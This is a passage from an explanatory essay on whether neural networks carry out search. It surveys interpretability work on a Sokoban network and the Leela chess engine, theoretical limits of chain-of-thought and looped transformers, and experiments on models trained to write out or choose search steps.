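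Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, then explained much of the mechanism from the network's weights. The network's main state consists of 96 channels, each of which stores one number for every square of the board. In 59 of them, the numbers represent routes. A high number in a "box right" channel means that a box on that square will be pushed right. The network builds a plan as follows:

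1. It marks the first squares of possible routes next to the boxes, the targets and the player.
2. It extends each route by a square at a time, forward or backward. It continues straight ahead more readily than it turns.
3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative numbers. These spread back along a route that runs into them and erase it, so that another route can grow.
4. If routes lead in different directions from the same square, each one weakens the others until only the strongest is left.

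The researchers tested the last step on a level with two equally good routes, one starting down and the other starting right. Normally, one route soon suppressed the other. When they removed the connections between the "down" and "right" channels, both routes stayed active. Erasing what the 59 route channels had stored from earlier steps reduced the share of levels solved by 58%, while doing the same to the other 37 channels reduced it by 11%.

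This is search, because the network generates several routes, eliminates some and chooses between the rest. It extends these routes over a grid with at most 64 open squares instead of building a tree of board positions, so it never lists the possible arrangements of the level's four boxes, of which there can be more than 600,000. Separate channels store pushes planned for later, so two boxes can cross the same square at different times. The network's evaluation of routes is crude because it doesn't store their lengths. It usually picks the shorter route only because that route connects a box to a target sooner. The researchers used this to make the network take the longer of two routes.

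The mechanism also works outside its training conditions, as the critic of the chess results thought an algorithm should. The network had trained only on 10 × 10 boards, but it solved a 40 × 40 level after Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied the weights that extend routes by 1.4. They consider the network a mesa-optimiser, the kind of system that Hubinger and colleagues described in 2019.

This planner is compact because it reuses the same weights, applying one rule for extending a route at every square and in every round. Planning may not require this reuse, though, because Bush and colleagues also found evidence of planning in a Sokoban network without recurrence.

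The Sokoban work also shows that failing to find search in a network does not establish that the network lacks it. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues found solid evidence of a plan but "very little evidence in favor of search". Their probes did not reveal several plans at once or a mechanism for choosing between them. A year later, they read the network's weights and found that possible routes compete. Nobody has described Leela's weights in comparable detail.

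### Which algorithm fits Leela

A textbook tree search would generate positions, evaluate them and pass the scores back one ply at a time. If Leela did this to a fixed depth, it should find every mate within that depth and then become much worse. Lin and colleagues tested BT4 on Lichess puzzles, using one forward pass per move:

| Puzzle | Plies to checkmate | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| Mate in one | 1 | 99.6% |
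| Mate in two | 3 | 97.0% |
| Mate in three | 5 | 89.0% |
| Mate in four | 7 | 77.6% |
| Mate in five | 9 | 70.7% |

The gradual decline is consistent with a network that follows some lines and misses others, or with one whose patterns become less reliable in longer combinations. A long mate often starts with a check that looks attractive even without lookahead, so the result for mate in five doesn't show that BT4 looks nine plies ahead.

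BT4 rarely misses mate in one, but it did in a position where White's queen could give checkmate by taking a pawn on h7. It gave this move a probability of 28.8% and preferred a pawn capture, at 35.8%. When Lin and colleagues removed White's pawn on g2, which has nothing to do with the mate, the probability of the queen move rose to 91.7%. Suppressing only the feature that detects this pawn had almost the same effect. They traced the error to the network giving too much weight to defence, since the pawn protects White's queen and shields the king. A program that tried each legal move and checked for mate would have found the queen move with or without the pawn.

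The forgotten puzzles support the same conclusion. Sandmann and colleagues used Leela's value output to evaluate two positions from each puzzle, the one after the solution and the one after the move Leela had preferred. It rated the solution higher in 97% of the puzzles. Applying the value output to the resulting positions would therefore correct most of these errors, but a single pass evidently doesn't do this. It would be hard to do within one pass anyway, because the value output itself depends on all 15 layers.

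Leela's provisional moves also don't look like the output of a search that gets steadily deeper. In a tournament between the layers, Sandmann and colleagues measured a rating of 993 after six layers and only 1082 after eleven, but 1670 after fourteen and 2268 after the last. In one puzzle whose solution is a knight sacrifice on g3, the network favoured queen moves at first, then captures, then checks, then a quiet rook move, and chose the sacrifice only at the end. This sequence looks more like a series of increasingly refined heuristics, although a program that deepened its search one ply at a time could also switch moves.

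Information about later moves also reaches the first move differently than it would in a tree search. Cruz found that in some puzzles, head 12 carried information from the fifth ply directly to the first rather than through the moves in between. Probes could read the opponent's replies from the activations, but patching the squares of those replies had little direct effect. In a tree search, by contrast, the value of a move depends on the opponent's best reply. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the replies in these puzzles were nearly forced. The network had little reason to compare replies, and the experiments could hardly have detected it doing so.

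Shallow, parallel look-ahead over a few candidate lines explains more of the results. For each promising move, the network combines information about what the move would make possible, mostly two plies later and sometimes further ahead, with ordinary positional information such as king safety. The output stage adds this up into a score for every move and compares the scores. The network can do all of this on different squares at once, so it needs few layers and no list of future positions. This also explains why a preference for safety can outweigh a correct line, since look-ahead is only one of several contributions to a move's score.

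Choosing a move by comparing several candidates is search in a weak sense. It is still unclear how much the network works out the consequences of each candidate when scoring it. The piece-head experiment is the best evidence that it does this to some extent, because those heads seem to apply the general rule for how a rook moves to a rook that isn't on the square yet. Much of the remaining evidence could be explained by a large stock of patterns that span several moves, and a network like Leela probably combines both methods.

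## What changes when a model can write out or repeat its steps?

Leela makes one pass per position, but a language model can write tokens before its answer, which researchers call a chain of thought. *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (2026) describes how each token the model writes carries signals from deep layers back to shallow ones.

A model runs through all of its layers again for each token it writes. Gemma 3 27B has 62 layers, so it can run up to 62,000 layers one after another while writing 1,000 tokens. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) proves that with T written tokens, a transformer of fixed depth can compute anything that a circuit with T gates can, if its width grows with the logarithm of the text's length.

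However, each token carries little information from the top layer back to the first. Gemma 3 has a vocabulary of about 262,000 tokens, so a token carries at most 18 bits, while the vector it came from holds about 86,000 bits. Later passes can also read earlier vectors through attention, but their lower layers can use results computed near the top only if those results affect the choice of tokens.

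### How power grows with the number of steps

How much a chain of thought adds depends on its length. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) showed this by having a transformer imitate a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer in which a head moves along a tape, reading and writing one symbol at a time. The transformer writes one token for each step of the machine, so a computation of t steps takes t tokens. Each token records the symbol written and the direction in which the head moved. To find the symbol under the head, the transformer adds up the earlier moves to get the head's position, finds the last time the head was there, and looks up the symbol from that step.

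| Written tokens, for an input of length n | What a transformer can compute |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC0 |
| Proportional to log n | Still only problems in TC0 |
| Proportional to n | Anything a machine with a fixed number of internal states can recognise, such as the final order of five objects after a long series of swaps |
| Proportional to n² | Reachability in graphs with one-way connections |
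| Any polynomial in n | Exactly the problems in P |

Merrill and Sabharwal proved only that the problems a transformer can solve with chains of logarithmic length need no more than logarithmic memory. A survey by Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, gives the tighter limit of TC0. Chains this short add little because few are possible. If each of 17 tokens can be only 0 or 1, there are 131,072 possible chains, and a circuit could check them all at once.

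Longer chains make some of the excluded searches possible. Depth-first search in a fixed order and planning in a Markov decision process are both in P, so a chain of polynomial length is enough. Such a chain is not enough for perfect play in generalised chess, because some problems in EXPTIME are provably outside P, or for Sokoban unless P equals PSPACE. These results show that suitable weights exist, but not that training would find them. Merrill and Sabharwal also assumed idealised attention and a slightly modified normalisation step, and they warned that a polynomial number of passes through a large model would probably take too much computation in practice.

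Reachability may take fewer than n² tokens. *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (2025) considers transformers in which each attention head reads a single position. On some graphs, the number of tokens they must write grows at least in proportion to the number of connections times the logarithm of the number of nodes. Writing out a breadth-first search matches this growth rate. For 1,000 nodes and 3,000 connections, that is about 30,000 tokens instead of a million, ignoring constant factors. Transformers trained on written searches of this kind were perfectly accurate on graphs with up to 35 nodes.

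### One search, token by token

Suppose A leads to B and C, C leads to D, and D leads to E. A depth-first search starts at A and has to reach E. The prompt uses three tokens for each of the four connections, plus one for the start and one for the goal, which makes 14. The model then writes one token per pass:

| Pass | Tokens in context | Token written | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 | B | A leads to B and C, and B comes first in the list |
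| 2 | 15 | A | B leads nowhere, so the search goes back |
| 3 | 16 | C | B already appears in the search, which leaves C |
| 4 | 17 | D | C leads only to D |
| 5 | 18 | E | D leads only to E |
| 6 | 19 | stop | E is the goal |

The path from A to E has three moves, but the search took six passes: two to enter and leave the dead end, three to follow the path, and one to stop. The stop token matters because the length of a search depends on what it finds. Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues point out in *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) that neither a single forward pass nor a chain of thought with a fixed number of tokens can keep going until it reaches the goal.

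The context grows with every token the model writes. Over the six passes, the model attended to 99 tokens in total, counting repeats. For a prompt of P tokens and a search of T tokens, the total is P × T + T(T − 1)/2, so in a long search it grows with the square of the length of the search. After a short prompt, the total is about 50 million for a search of 10,000 tokens and about 5 billion for one of 100,000. The rest of the work stays the same for each token because the software stores what it computed for earlier tokens.

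This search is short because the model can check the whole text for nodes it has visited. *Reasoning about Reasoning* (2026) analyses a model that can take in only a little of the earlier text at each step. It can still search a graph if, each time it visits a node, it writes a token for every node in the graph to record which ones it has visited and which it still has to visit. That takes up to n² tokens for a graph with n nodes, or up to a million for 1,000 nodes.

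Writing removes the limit on serial steps, but each state the model writes down takes at least one pass. A full four-ply search in chess contains 1,544,761 positions. Even at one token per position, writing them all would take twelve times as many tokens as Gemma 3 27B can read at once. At roughly 2 billion operations per token, Gemma 3 1B would need about 3 × 10^15 operations to write them, while an ordinary program can count the material in a position with 64 additions. The length of the text now grows exponentially, instead of the width of the network. A model can reduce this growth by choosing better branches, or by looking a few steps ahead within each pass, as Ma and Sojoudi's deeper networks do.

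### Models trained on written searches

In *Beyond A**, Lehnert, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024) trained transformers to write out the steps of A*. They logged an event whenever A* added a state to its list of candidates or took one off to expand it. In mazes, each event takes five tokens: the type of event, two coordinates, the cost so far and the estimated cost remaining. For a 3 × 3 maze with a path of three moves, the log takes 45 tokens and the path another 12.

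In more than 90% of test mazes, the transformers wrote these logs, thousands of tokens long, without an error. With 100,000 or fewer training mazes, even the smallest of these models, with 15 million parameters, beat much larger ones trained to write only the solution.

Such logs can be very long even for small Sokoban puzzles. The puzzles had two boxes on a 7 × 7 grid and fewer than 50,000 possible states each, but some of A*'s logs were almost 100,000 tokens long. To fit the training into memory, Lehnert and colleagues kept only logs of up to 10,000 tokens, so their results cover only puzzles that A* solves fairly quickly.

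They then trained the model to search more efficiently than A*. For each training puzzle, the model wrote 32 searches, and the researchers kept the shortest one that ended in an optimal plan, if it was shorter than the original log. They trained the model on these shorter searches and repeated the process twice. The final model, Searchformer, has 45 million parameters and found an optimal plan for 93.7% of 200 test puzzles. On the puzzles it solved optimally, its searches were on average 26.8% shorter than those of A*. A model of the same size that wrote only solutions found optimal plans for 86.8% of the puzzles, and one with 757 million parameters did so for 92.2%, so in these small puzzles a much larger network could close most of the gap left by not writing out the search.

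The scoring is lenient, because a puzzle counted as solved if any of 64 attempts contained an optimal plan. Unlike A*, Searchformer isn't guaranteed to find the shortest plan. Lehnert and colleagues also note that the length of a search may grow exponentially with the length of the plan, in which case a 27% reduction helps little. If the search doubled in length with each extra move, the reduction would offset the growth from less than half a move.

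In *Stream of Search*, also from 2024, Kanishk Gandhi and colleagues trained a language model on searches for solutions to Countdown puzzles, including the dead ends. This model solved more puzzles than one trained only on ideal solution paths.

### Keeping only a stack

Searchformer keeps every earlier step in its context, but a depth-first search needs only the current path and its untried branches. *Planning with Transformers* (Futuhi and Sturtevant, 2026) therefore puts a small transformer in a loop with a stack, a list in which a program adds and removes items only at the top. In each round, the program removes the top item and gives it to the model, which writes the items that replace it. The model's input is only that top item, so it stays about the same length however long the search runs.

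They used this set-up to run depth-first search in mazes. Each item was a full description of the maze with the current position, and the model wrote a new item for each square it could move to next. The model succeeded in 449 of 450 searches in mazes it had not seen in training. The searches generated an average of 26 positions in 11 × 11 mazes and 242 in 31 × 31 mazes.

The system also solved the Tower of Hanoi puzzle with up to 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. The task was easier than the number of moves suggests, because the model followed a known recursive procedure that never has to compare alternatives. It read only one instruction at a time, either to move a disk or to move a stack of a given height from one peg to another, and for 20 disks there are at most 240 different instructions. In an earlier version, the model had to calculate the number of the memory block it would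 read next. That version succeeded 92% of the time on puzzles with up to 15 disks, and most of its failures were errors in this calculation.

A stack reduces the memory a search needs but not the number of passes, so the model would still have to process all 1.5 million positions in a full four-ply chess search. The mazes were also easier than most graphs because they had no loops, so there was only one route to each square. In a graph with loops, a search must also remember which states it has visited to avoid repeating work, and that record can grow as large as the graph.

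### Choosing where to search next

In the maze experiments, the stack determined which branch came next. *Transformers in the Dark* (Kim, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tests the opposite arrangement, in which the model's only task is to choose the next state. The search tree is hidden at first. At each step, the model picks an unvisited state, and a program returns that state's children and a noisy estimate of its value. The model has to find the best goal within a fixed number of steps.

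Kim and colleagues proved that three layers are enough for greedy search. The first layer marks the states that the search has visited, the second gives each unvisited state its parent's value, and the third picks the unvisited state with the highest value. For a method similar to MCTS, they needed 12 layers, and the transformer also has to write out its path down the tree before each choice. The number of layers stays the same however long the search runs, but the width has to grow to 26 + 7 × T × B, where T is the number of search steps and B is the maximum number of children per state. In a binary tree, 50 steps require a width of 726, and Gemma 3 27B's width of 5,376 would be enough for 382 steps.

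They also trained eight-layer transformers to imitate the search methods on binary trees of depth six. These networks found good goals about as often as the original methods, but those imitating the versions that resembled MCTS often assigned quite different probabilities to the next state than the originals did. One reason is that the training examples left out the path down the tree, so the network had to work it out within a single pass. So matching an algorithm's results didn't mean the network had learned the algorithm. The networks also handled somewhat longer searches and deeper trees than those in training, but did worse as the difference grew.

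### Several branches in one vector

A token names one node, so a written search follows one branch at a time. In a continuous chain of thought, the software feeds the top layer's output vector back in as the next input instead of choosing a token. *Reasoning by Superposition* (Zhu, Hao and colleagues, 2025) showed that such a vector can hold many nodes at once.

They constructed a transformer with two layers. The first layer gathers the two ends of each connection at a single token. In the second layer, the current vector attends to every connection that starts at a node already in the vector, and adds the nodes at the other ends. The feed-forward block then removes noise and gives all the nodes equal weight. In the graph above, the vector starts with A, then gains B and C in the first step, D in the second, and E in the third. This is breadth-first search, and it never has to backtrack.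 The number of steps depends on how far apart the nodes are, not on how many there are.

A transformer of this size, trained on problems that took three or four steps, solved almost all of them. One that wrote its steps as text solved about 75%, and a 12-layer version of that model solved 83%. Guessing would solve 50%. The vectors contained the nodes that the theory predicts, but with unequal weights. Nodes at the edge of the search had more weight than those already explored, and nodes on the correct path had the most. This weighting resembles a heuristic.

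Training can produce a network that keeps several branches under consideration, although it could instead learn to commit to one. *Emergence of Superposition*, a follow-up by Zhu, Hao and colleagues (2025), found that the strength with which the vector picks out matching connections rises early in training and then levels off. As a result, the network gives similar weight to several branches while the correct one is still uncertain.

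The gain over text is hard to state exactly. Merrill and Sabharwal proved only that n² written steps are enough for reachability, although *Emergence of Frontier Superposition* (2026) describes n² as the minimum.

The width of the vector limits how many nodes it can hold. Zhu and colleagues give every token its own direction, so their construction needs at least three numbers per token, or more than 3,000 for a graph with 1,000 nodes. Overlapping directions would save space, but they make nodes harder to tell apart when the vector holds many. In chess, the vector would fill up within a few plies, just as the residual stream does in a single pass. The vector also doesn't record which node led to which, so finding the path takes extra work. People can't read the vector, so every step adds to the model's opaque serial depth.

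### Running the same layers again

A looped transformer feeds the vectors at all positions back through the same layers, so it can use one copy of a subroutine in every round of a search. This answers the objection in *Searching for Search* that a transformer would have to learn its evaluation function again for each stage.

*A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (Xu and Sato, 2025) compares written steps with loops. It represents a computation as a graph in which each node is a small calculation that uses the results of earlier ones. A chain of thought can work through this graph one node at a time, so the number of tokens is proportional to the graph's size. A looped transformer can calculate every node at the same depth at once, so the number of loops is proportional to the graph's depth. A full four-ply search would take about 1.5 million written steps or about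 eight loops, four to generate the positions and four to pass the scores back. In Xu and Sato's construction, however, the number of parameters grows with the size of the graph, so the looped network would need room for all of the positions and would grow exponentially with search depth.

A looped transformer can solve graph reachability by path doubling with about log n loops, while a transformer that writes the same number of tokens stays inside TC0. But each loop recomputes the vectors for the whole text, whereas a written step computes them only for the newest token. Writing also lets the software choose tokens at random. Xu and Sato proved that random choices let a model estimate quantities, such as the number of solutions to a problem, that a looped model without randomness may be unable to estimate.

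*Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* (2026) tests a looped transformer on reachability. When the path had N steps, the trained network was almost perfect with N or more loops but no better than chance with N − 1, so it seems to have advanced one step per loop instead of finding the fastest method, which is to double its reach with each loop. It was trained on paths of up to five steps and could follow paths of eight with enough loops, but at ten steps its accuracy fell to chance.

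### Search in reasoning models

Reasoning models are language models trained to write a long chain of thought before answering. They can write down a plan, reject it and go back, so they have what they need to search. In controlled tests, however, small open-weight models have searched poorly. When Kim and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B on hidden binary trees, it found the best goal about as often as a program that picks unvisited states at random, and it did worse with its thinking mode on.

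Futuhi and Sturtevant replaced their own model with Qwen3.5-9B, which is about 778 times larger, and Qwen failed every maze. It usually made a mistake at the first step. With thinking turned on, it wrote long attempts to correct its mistakes but introduced new ones. The comparison favored the small model, which had trained on this exact format, while Qwen saw at most one example.

Futuhi and Sturtevant also cite a 2025 study by Shojaee and colleagues, whose prompts gave reasoning models an algorithm for each puzzle. Beyond a certain puzzle size, success fell almost to zero, and the models did not reason for longer on the harder puzzles. The length of the answers may explain some failures on large puzzles. The shortest solution to the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks has 32,767 moves, and at five tokens per move it wouldn't fit in a 128,000-token context.

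These models are much weaker than the best ones of late 2026, so the results don't show how well current models search. High scores on reasoning benchmarks don't show this either, because a model can reach a correct answer by recalling a similar problem. Nwadike and colleagues argue that researchers should check that each written step is valid and that the model relied on the steps. A dead end in a chain of thought is evidence of search only if it affected what the model did next.

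### Search by the model or by a program

Many systems that search with a language model use an ordinary program to run part of the search. The program might prompt the model for possible next steps, prompt it again to rate them, and then select which branch to continue. Such a system can search well even if the model itself cannot, just as Leela's engine searches by running its network hundreds of times.

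| System | Generates options | Evaluates them | Chooses the next one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chain of thought | Model | Model | Model |
| Futuhi and Sturtevant's maze search | Model | Nobody, the search only checks for the goal | Program, using the stack |
| Kim and colleagues' hidden trees | Program | Program | Model |
| Language model with external tree search | Model | Model | Program |
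| Leela with MCTS | Program, using the rules of chess | Network | Program |

Kim and colleagues compared two of these arrangements on a task in which Qwen3-8B had to get from one academic paper to another by following links between papers. Working alone, the model reached the target 26.2% of the time. When a program chose the next paper using a rule from MCTS, the rate rose only to 28.6%, so better choices helped little while the model's suggestions and ratings were poor. They then trained the model on searches that Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash had carried out with such a program. After training, the model succeeded 50.0% of the time alone and 54.8% with the program, a difference within the margin of error. It had learned to do most of what the program did for it, although Kim and colleagues still thought an external program might be more practical.

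A program can also help by breaking up the task. Zhang and colleagues gave eight open-weight language models problems with tool calls nested eight levels deep, where each call needs the result of the one inside it. The models' accuracy was between 1% and 15% when they handled all the levels at once, and rose to between 43% and 99% when a separate model call handled each level.
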